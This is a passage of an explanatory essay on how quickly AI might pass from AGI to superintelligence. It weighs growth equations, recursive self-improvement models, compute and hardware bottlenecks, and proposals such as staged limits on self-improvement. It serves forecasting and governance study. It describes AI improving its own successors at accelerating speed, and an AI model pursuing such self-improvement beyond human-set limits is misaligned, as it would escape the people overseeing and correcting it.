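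If this is true, improving the "brain" of an AI would soon stop helping, because its surroundings would limit it. Chollet added that no individual human has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation develops AI, so a machine slightly more intelligent than one person would only be joining an effort by millions of people. Civilisation also already improves itself, since scientists build tools that help later scientists. Yet science seems to advance at a roughly steady pace, despite exponential growth in the resources devoted to it.

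Chollet later defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how different the new tasks are. On this definition, as Thorstad notes, a benchmark such as ARC might measure intelligence. His definition allows that one system can learn better than another, but he denies that better learning inside one machine would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

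The best reply is that an AGI would start with humanity's written knowledge and software, access to its laboratories, and copies of itself to work with. Digital systems can share what they have learned much more completely than people can, so Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent AIs would eventually evolve much faster than human culture. Even if intelligence comes mainly from civilisation rather than individual brains, a civilisation of AIs could still have an intelligence explosion. Brains also matter a great deal, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home learns far less than a child raised there.

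This reply is stronger for research done on computers, where AIs can build much of their own environment, than for discoveries that need the physical world. Genewein and colleagues discuss a related possibility, which they call the abstraction barrier. AI learns mostly from concepts that people have already formed, such as force or energy, and may be unable to form concepts as new as those once were from raw observations. They consider it very unlikely that a current type of model trained only on writing from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are not evidence against such a barrier, since the AI systems were working on problems that people had already stated in human concepts.

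If the barrier is real, an AI would have to form new ideas by observing and experimenting, and its progress could slow to the pace of ordinary science. Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AGIs might still far surpass people, even if no single AGI could cross the barrier. Chollet's objection is therefore weakest against a takeoff in software and mathematics, and strongest against Goertzel's expectation that AI would become far superior to humans in every field within a few years.

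## What do mathematical models say about the speed of the transition?

As AI improves, it can do more of the research on its successors, but each further improvement may be harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have a standard equation for this, which gives a transition of two years or of centuries depending on the inputs. Nobody has good measurements of the most important inputs, so the equation can't show which is right, but it does show what someone who predicts "a few years" has to assume.

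### The growth equation

Let A be the capability of AI. The simplest models assume that the speed at which A grows depends only on how large it already is:

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here dA/dt is the gain in capability A per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the growth exponent. If r is 1, doubling A also doubles the rate of gain, so every doubling takes equally long. This is exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. A then goes to infinity at a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

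Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. For illustration, the first doubling in the table takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 14 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
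| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 completely changes the long-run outcome but only halves the time the first ten doublings take. For those ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, to happen in about three years, r has to be around 1.5 or the first doubling has to take much less than a year.

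### More researchers, harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that helps to explain where r comes from. He was describing the growth of technology in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers produce only 1.74 times as much. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same percentage gain takes 1.41 times as much research once technology has doubled. With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth would therefore keep falling. Jones suggested that technology has grown exponentially only because the population has too.

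AI researchers could multiply much faster than people. If AI does all the research, the workforce L equals C × A, where C is the available computing power and A is the amount of research labour that AI gets out of each unit of it. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

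Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.3. When A doubles, the workforce doubles and its research output rises by 74%, while the next doubling requires only 41% more research. Each doubling therefore takes 19% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take 4.7 years in total.

Swapping the two values makes r 0.7. With each doubling, output then rises by only 41% while difficulty rises by 74%, so the next doubling takes 23% longer. Ten doublings take 30 years. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation alone does not guarantee an explosion.

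Companies will probably keep adding computers, which would make growth faster than in these examples. But the equation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and a shortage of it could slow even a very large workforce.

### Estimates for AI software

Papers on this subject use the letter r in two ways. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses it for the ratio λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. This ratio is above 1 exactly when the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, is above 1, but the two numbers usually differ. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.6, the exponent is 1.3, and each doubling takes 19% less time than the last. Halving both values leaves the ratio at 1.6 but lowers the exponent to 1.15, and each doubling then takes only 10% less time.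 The ratio alone shows whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. The figures Thorstad cites for the history of chips give a ratio of about 5 but no separate value for λ or β.

Eth and Davidson concluded that the limited evidence on AI software pointed to a ratio above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They ran many simulations of what happens once AI can fully automate AI research. They estimated about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

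A ratio of 1.2 produces only mild acceleration. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before. More of the speed in a typical simulation must therefore come from the sudden increase in research labour when AI takes over than from the feedback that follows. The range also extends well below 1, where progress would jump at first and then slow down.

The simulations need a limit on how efficient AI software can become, which was estimated from interviews about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the brain. In a reply to a reader, the paper's author accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulations assumed, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range could also include cases in which software reaches its limit sooner than the simulations assumed.

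### Infinity in four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of a singularity in 1985. Computers were doubling in speed at regular intervals, and he imagined that AI took over the research that kept this going. Whenever computers became twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them would also think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half the time. If the first took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, then three. The total is

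2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which computers would be infinitely fast. This is the same pattern as r = 2 in the growth equation.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the improvement doesn't have to be exponential. Suppose that the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first and takes 1/n² as long to develop. If the first generation takes two years, the second takes six months and the third less than three months. Infinitely many generations would take a total of 3.3 years.

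If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the development times are 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years, and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity, but it grows very slowly. Ten generations take about six years and a thousand take about 15. Moravec found that a singularity requires speed to grow only slightly faster than in this case, at a rate a little above n × log n × log(log n) and so on.

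Solomonoff's example is weak because the tenth doubling would take only about a day and a half. In that time, AI would have to design a chip twice as fast, manufacture it and start running on it. The example also doesn't account for each doubling needing more research than the last.

### Why improvement comes in steps

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined these models in August 2026 in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to find a better method, train a model with it and put the model to work before it can speed up the research. The generation time is the length of this cycle.

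The difference is large when growth is fast. If r = 2, and k and the starting capability are both 1, capability in the continuous version becomes infinite after one year. If the gains instead arrive in a single step at the end of each year, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3.3 million. Capability stays finite at every date as long as the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

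Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold. First, the total length of all the cycles must be finite, which requires the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough. Second, the total gain from all the cycles must be infinite.

He illustrates this with two imaginary systems. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A, an enormous factor that grows each time. It never reaches a singularity because its cycles do not shorten quite fast enough. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, yet the system reaches a singularity.

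But the second system is not faster in any practical sense. It takes about 101 years to reach infinity, and after more than 13 years and a million cycles it has gained only about 14 units. The system without a singularity, starting from 1, passes 2,000 in less than two years. Knowing whether growth has a singularity therefore barely helps predict whether superintelligence would follow AGI within a few years.

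It is also hard to tell from early measurements which kind of growth is under way. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the standard equation would suggest a singularity. Ord points out that growth rates can keep rising without one. If the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, it would reach 120% in the twelfth month. Capability would have risen 310-fold in that year but would remain finite at every later date.

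Kurzweil, who popularized the word "singularity", thought a mathematical singularity, in which growth reaches infinity in a finite time, was unlikely. He preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A, in which growth outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity, and remarked that it was hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. This equation could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew. Growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is a rare special case when improvement is continuous, but it is the normal result when improvement comes in cycles with a minimum length.

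### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could shorten the generation time to zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but that software is only a small part of the system, and improvements to it soon run out if nothing else changes. Better methods for pre-training take months to develop and apply, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

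He describes a plausible course for an explosion. At first, AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI does more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually the possible improvements begin to run out, and capability levels off.

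The plateau could be far below perfect intelligence. The best possible neural network might still be much worse than some other design that the AI never finds, or the available data might not contain what the AI needs to learn certain skills. Growth could also cause trouble without accelerating indefinitely. If AI made research ten times as fast and kept it at that speed, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

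An example with invented numbers shows how a minimum cycle length affects the forecast. Capability doubles in every cycle. The first cycle takes 12 months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, until cycles reach a minimum of one month.

| Cycle | Length in months | Months since the start | Capability at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 20 | 4 |
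| 3 | 5.9 | 26 | 8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 30 | 16 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 33 | 32 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 35 | 64 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 37 | 128 |
| 8 | 1 | 38 | 256 |
| 9 | 1 | 39 | 512 |
| 10 | 1 | 40 | 1,024 |

The thousandfold gain takes about 40 months, or 39 without the one-month minimum, so the minimum hardly affects this forecast. It matters much more afterwards, because capability would then double every month for as long as there was room to improve, instead of becoming infinite in month 40.

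The result changes when one alters a single assumption.

| Assumption | Time to about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.3 years |
| The first cycle takes 6 months | 1.8 years |
| Capability rises by only half in each cycle | 3.9 years |
| The minimum is 3 months | 4 years |
| The minimum is 6 months | 5.7 years |
| Each cycle is only 10% shorter than the one before | 6.5 years |
| Cycles do not get shorter | 10 years |

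The size of the gain per cycle matters little here. If capability rises by half each cycle instead of doubling, it takes 17 cycles to reach nearly 1,000 times its starting level, but the last ten take a month each. If every cycle took 12 months, those 17 cycles would take 17 years. A forecast of "a few years" therefore depends mainly on cycles becoming short soon. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, which would let outsiders check whether cycles are getting shorter.

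### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has tried to replace invented numbers like these with estimates. Its model covers the whole period from today's AI to superintelligence, and the part about takeoff begins with the Automated Coder. At that point a company can write the code for any experiment very quickly, but it is short of computing power to run experiments and research taste to choose good ones. The project expects improvements in taste to be the main cause of any software-driven intelligence explosion.

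In the model, AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, while further improvements become harder to find. This is similar to the balance between λ and β, except that AI researchers get better instead of more numerous. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more computers. In some simulations, AI then goes from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, taste improves too slowly, the acceleration dies out, and reaching superintelligence requires more computing power.

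In December 2025, Eli Lifland published both the model's results with his inputs and his own adjusted estimates.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the chances mainly because the model leaves out how AI could help with chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A company with an abundance of AI researchers could also choose projects that need less computing power. These reasons are sensible, but a 17-point increase for the three-year period makes his forecast depend heavily on effects outside the model.

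In an interview a few months later, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave a median of two years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, with about a 20% chance that it would take ten years or more. His median for the shorter step, from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, was about one and a quarter years. His median dates for these two milestones were three years apart, more than twice his median for the time between them.

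Goertzel starts counting at human-level AGI, which is closer to top-expert-dominating AI than to the Automated Coder. Top-expert-dominating AI is the later of those two milestones, so the time from it to superintelligence can't be longer. Lifland must therefore give at least a 50% chance that superintelligence follows it within two years. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance at 10% within two years of HLMI. The milestones differ, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap between these estimates. Lifland's view of takeoff is therefore close to Goertzel's, though Lifland expects AGI several years later.

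### Training runs and other delays

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model to simulate the leading company's training runs. The earlier version did not account for the training needed to apply a software improvement. If an automated researcher finds a better training method while a large run is under way, the company may have to wait until the next run to benefit fully. The change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. One would expect this from Ord's argument, because the earlier version in effect left out part of the generation time.

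Lifland published his intervals before this change, so they may be a little too short. But at the same time he revised two other inputs in the opposite direction, after seeing early results from a test of research taste. He now expects AI's taste to improve faster, and he estimates that the best human researchers' taste gives them a fourfold advantage over the median researcher, up from 3.7-fold. A larger advantage means that an AI company gains more from automating the best researchers instead of average ones.

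Brendan Halstead made separate allowances for what the model leaves out. He capped the step from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years in some simulations and left it uncapped in others, to represent AI's effect on hardware. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, to represent unforeseen delays. These are rough guesses, but the minimum is reasonable because the model had until recently omitted something as basic as retraining.

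The model is also complicated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the then-current version and offers an alternative with eight. Changing one of the 33, which controls whether longer time horizons become easier to achieve, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The extra parameters let the model represent more of what might happen, but each is another guess that could be wrong. The group's newer method, based on coding uplift, depends less on the time-horizon parameter.

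The takeoff half of the model is less certain because researchers have data on coding but none on what happens after AI replaces human researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in the December 2025 update that he didn't trust the model very much on dates and trusted it even less on takeoff speeds. He still considered it the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, and he may be right. Even so, a percentage such as 43% is best read as a result of the modelers' guesses about research taste, not a measurement.

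### The growth of research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a different calculation, which covers all of science and technology, not just AI research. Their main argument doesn't require r to be above 1. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. This has little effect on the combined total while AI's share is small, but once that share is comparable to humanity's, the total starts to grow at nearly AI's rate.

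If human effort grows by 4% a year, a rate 500 times higher is 2,000%, or a 21-fold increase every year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI now does 1% as much research as people do. It would do about 20% as much after one year and about four times as much after two. Total research would grow little for most of the first year, then more than quadruple in the second.

The estimate depends on several trends continuing. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add roughly another factor of three. Multiplied together, these trends improve the best models as much as increasing computing power more than 30-fold a year would. The factors are uncertain. For 2022 to 2024, the 90%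 confidence interval for the growth in training computing power ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold, and the threefold gain from improvements after pre-training is an informal estimate by Anthropic.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which means progress at least ten times as fast as usual. As a rough estimate from Jones's equation, ten times the output requires 100 times the research effort if λ is 0.5 and 10,000 times if λ is 0.25. If effort grows 21-fold a year, it reaches the higher level only about a year and a half after the lower one. If ideas get harder to find, the required effort rises further, but while effort grows this quickly, even steeply diminishing returns cause only a short delay.

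The weaker assumption is that the growth will last. Part of it comes from companies spending more on computers each year, and spending can't multiply indefinitely. More thinking also helps some fields much more than others. The paper predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect research that consists mostly of thought to speed up greatly, but a century of progress in every field within ten years is a much bolder prediction.

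### What does A measure?

In most of these models, A is efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a unit of computing power provides. A thousandfold increase in A gives a company more artificial researchers without making them more intelligent, so it differs from the 1,000H that Loosemore and Goertzel describe. The best-developed models of an intelligence explosion therefore leave out intelligence. Ord calls what they describe a labour explosion. He treats it as a lower limit on what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

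Modellers often use efficiency because they can measure it. Intelligence has no agreed definition, and even people who agree that one system is more intelligent than another might disagree about whether it is twice or ten times as intelligent. As with chess ratings, the choice of scale, for example A or its logarithm, changes the apparent speed of progress. A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

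Some measures of an AI's performance can go to infinity without the AI becoming superintelligent. For example, an AI that processes invoices might make one mistake in every 100. If it improves to one mistake in 1,000, the number of invoices between mistakes rises tenfold, but its accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.9%. If it stops making mistakes altogether, the number of invoices between mistakes becomes infinite, but the AI has only become a useful tool for processing invoices with 100% accuracy.

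METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, according to Ord. An infinite horizon would mean that AI could reliably complete tasks like those in METR's tests, however long they took. The AI might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality, which those tests don't measure. Efficiency is also a limited guide, because even unlimited computing power might not teach current types of AI to do well at work where answers can't be checked automatically.

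This also affects the AI Futures Model. To estimate when top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence will arrive, the model simulates how good AI becomes at AI research and then converts this into general ability. The AI Futures Project describes this conversion as very rough. If each field needs its own data and practice, as forecasters with later dates tend to expect, superintelligence would arrive later than the model predicts.

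## What could stretch the transition to decades or stop it?

The forecasting models that predict a takeoff lasting a few years mostly assume that more or better AI researchers are enough to speed up AI research. But researchers also need chips for experiments and a way to judge the results, and the chips need factories and electricity. Companies or governments could also decide to slow down. Some of these limits would delay superintelligence itself, while others would mainly delay its economic effects.

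### Computing power for experiments

Suppose AI gives a laboratory ten times as many researchers but no more chips. If every idea needs its own large test, the extra researchers have to wait for chips and progress is no faster. Progress speeds up if they can use the extra thinking to choose better tests and run smaller ones.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of staff rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its computing power per employee. If σ is 0, neither input can replace the other. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of either eventually holds up the work. Above 1, they are substitutes. With equal weights on computing power K and researchers L, the usual formula is

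research effort = (½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The table keeps K at 1 and raises L.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would only double research effort. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how such a ceiling would affect an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates whenever extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. If it is below 1, growth accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because human researchers could then cause an explosion without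 AI.

They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

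The same data can give opposite answers about whether computing can replace labour. Suppose that wages stay the same, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and the best models need 100 times as much of it. Companies respond by spending a larger share of their budgets on computing. If we count raw computing power, they have shifted spending towards something that got cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. But each large experiment now costs ten times as much, so if we count experiments instead, companies have shifted spending towards something that got more expensive, which suggests that they can't manage without it.

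Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing each company used for training. This in effect holds constant the number of large experiments, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. The one-third figure came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs 10%. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

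Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and computing power each team gets, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The best reason to doubt the pessimistic estimate is that researchers can test ideas on small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu allow for this but assume that the saving in computing power stays fixed. AI with better research taste could keep increasing it, which would raise the ceiling on research effort. But some methods work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that improvements in algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones,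 so an AI that invented better methods might have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them. They add that researchers may have found such methods because they expected more computing power every year, and might find different ones if the supply stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI was already speeding up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration without more chips or staff. They calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff had reported working about four times as fast with AI. Even if the fourfold figure is right and AI had given them no speed-up at the start, the gain is only about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required roughly a tenfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues expect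 the gain per point to rise, and they made their estimate in September, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled.

If computing is the bottleneck, takeoff would proceed roughly as fast as companies could add chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under four years and a thousandfold increase just under six. A severe shortage of computing for experiments would therefore stretch a takeoff from months to years, but not to decades unless growth in the supply of chips also slowed.

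### Tasks without checkable answers

People could be a bottleneck too. If AI can do 90% of the tasks in AI research, people still have to do the other 10%, and the work can't speed up without limit until they do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates the limit. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort by at most a factor of

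(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ is now the elasticity between different research tasks. At α = 90%, the limit is tenfold if σ is 0 and about 370-fold at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61.

An explosion on fixed chips therefore requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly. It also requires AI to become more efficient to run, because otherwise the same chips have to cover more and more work. Tadepalli estimated both rates from recent trends, and both were fast enough in 49% of simulations. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not become efficient fast enough. The reverse happened in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are very uncertain. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, and including it would lower the figure.

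The estimate of how quickly AI takes over tasks may be too optimistic. It comes from METR's time horizons and assumes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before, so a human share of 50% would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. But METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with clear measures of success, and progress may be slower where nobody can score the result.

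The reason is how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program in seconds, so the model can learn from millions of attempts. A business strategy or a school reform may take years to succeed, and people may disagree about whether it has. A developer can start a thousand year-long trials at once but still has to wait a year for the first results. If the model needed ten rounds of these trials, each building on the last, training would take ten years.

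Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate without faster progress in the broad ones. Even within AI research, they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least in designing new architectures. This could produce a spurt of progress that fades. If two steps of training each account for half the cost and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by less than half, because the other step costs as much as before. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

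Reasoning models support Patel's view that improvements tend to spread to other tasks. Developers first got these models to work on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models then proved useful in many other fields. Cunningham and colleagues agree that narrow progress could quickly become broad, for example if a narrow system found a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

Redwood Research estimates that AI time horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, a gap of five to six doublings. Horizons on the randomly chosen tasks would reach the present level of the easily checked ones in roughly two years if they doubled every four months, and in almost four years if they doubled every eight. These estimates cover only work inside AI companies, so the delay could be much longer in fields where feedback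 takes years. A discovery that let AI learn from a few examples, as people do, could remove most of the delay.

### Chip plants and electricity

Software can spread to every data centre in a day, but more hardware takes years to build. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. Georgia's two newest nuclear reactors took about ten years to build. Installing chips that have already been made can be much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in about four months, with gas turbines supplying part of the power.

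AI could shorten some of these times. It could design plants, prepare permit applications, schedule the work and find faults in a new production line, and later it might control robots on the building site. It can't do much about the time concrete takes to harden or a supplier whose factory is full. AI might cut the time to build a plant from four years to two, but building one in four weeks would require a new kind of construction industry, which people or AI would have to build first.

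Using existing factories better is much quicker than building new ones, since manufacturing a new design takes months rather than years. Ben Goertzel forecasts that AGI would adapt chip factories within a year or two of its first software improvements. That is possible if the AGI only changes what the factories make, but much less believable if it has to build new ones.

The current growth in computing also depends on companies spending much more on chips each year, which they can't do indefinitely. The next table shows how long companies would take to multiply their computing power at different growth rates. The slowest rate is Genewein and colleagues' estimate of how much more computing a dollar buys each year, so it applies if spending stops growing.

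| Growth in computing power | Time to 100 times as much | Time to 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year, as now | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| Half that pace (doubling every 14 months) | 7.8 years | 12 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 11 years | 17 years |

A takeoff of more than a decade would be likely if progress depended mainly on additional computing and investment stopped growing. Local opposition is already one obstacle to investment. Cunningham and colleagues report that protests led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion had fallen through in three years. Investors may also lose patience with AI laboratories, which pay for most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue.

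But a human-level AGI would be worth a great deal of money, which its owners could spend on chips and power. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an economic feedback loop, which could sustain an acceleration even if better software alone could not. The speed of construction would limit this loop, so it fits a takeoff of five to ten years better than one of two or three.

### The world outside the laboratory

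Drug trials show how slow work in the physical world can be. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that in September Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a new trial a lung drug it had designed with AI. The trial is due to include 320 patients over 52 weeks. Even if an AI designed the next drug in an afternoon, the drug would still need a trial like this one. The AI could choose drugs that were less likely to fail and find earlier signs of whether they worked, but regulators would first need evidence that those signs were reliable.

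The best-known argument for a slow transition comes from a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which calls AI a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners redesigned their factories around them instead of just swapping them in for steam engines. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, users and regulators also want evidence of safety, which takes time to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

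They also doubt that greater intelligence would bring as much power as people who fear superintelligence assume. For example, they don't expect AI to predict elections much better than skilled people using simple tools, because chance limits how accurate anyone's predictions can be. This argument is convincing for elections, but it doesn't apply to fields such as mathematics, where AI has already solved problems that had been open for more than a century.

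Recent evidence supports them on adoption. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Yet AI's mathematical ability improved greatly at about the same time, so a slow effect on the economy is weak evidence that capabilities inside laboratories will rise slowly. Sarma and colleagues likewise treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages.

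AI laboratories also have few of the problems that slow adoption elsewhere. Their staff understand the technology, they can install a new model as soon as it is ready, and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. If AI improved mainly through work done on computers, it could become superintelligent while most hospitals and law firms were still deciding whether to adopt the previous year's model.

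The outside world could still delay superintelligence in two ways. Slow adoption would reduce revenue, and if investors lost confidence as a result, there would be less money for chips. AI may also need to learn from practice in fields where written knowledge is incomplete. Because superintelligence has to be broad, a few slow fields could delay it even if AI were far ahead in all the others.

In a podcast interview, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expects important advances in biology and medicine to follow this year's in mathematics. But he said it is hard to tell how much research will slow down once it needs data from the physical world, and that experts disagree widely (凤凰网, *山姆奥特曼最新访谈*, 2026, a Chinese translation of the interview).

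### Deliberate limits

On the same podcast, which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December 2026, Altman, the head of a leading AI company, said there should be limits on "how fast and how far" AI may go in improving itself. He was not very confident that companies could start full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong for people. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman considers himself a natural accelerationist and reached this conclusion with regret. He also said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", although he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

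Altman has a commercial interest in fast progress, which makes his request more credible. But a common limit would also stop competitors from overtaking OpenAI, so the request is not clearly against his interests.

A week earlier, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that AI laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. Takeoff would then happen in stages, with pauses between them. Altman told the podcast that the limits could rise as people became more capable or as AI got better at explaining complicated things to them.

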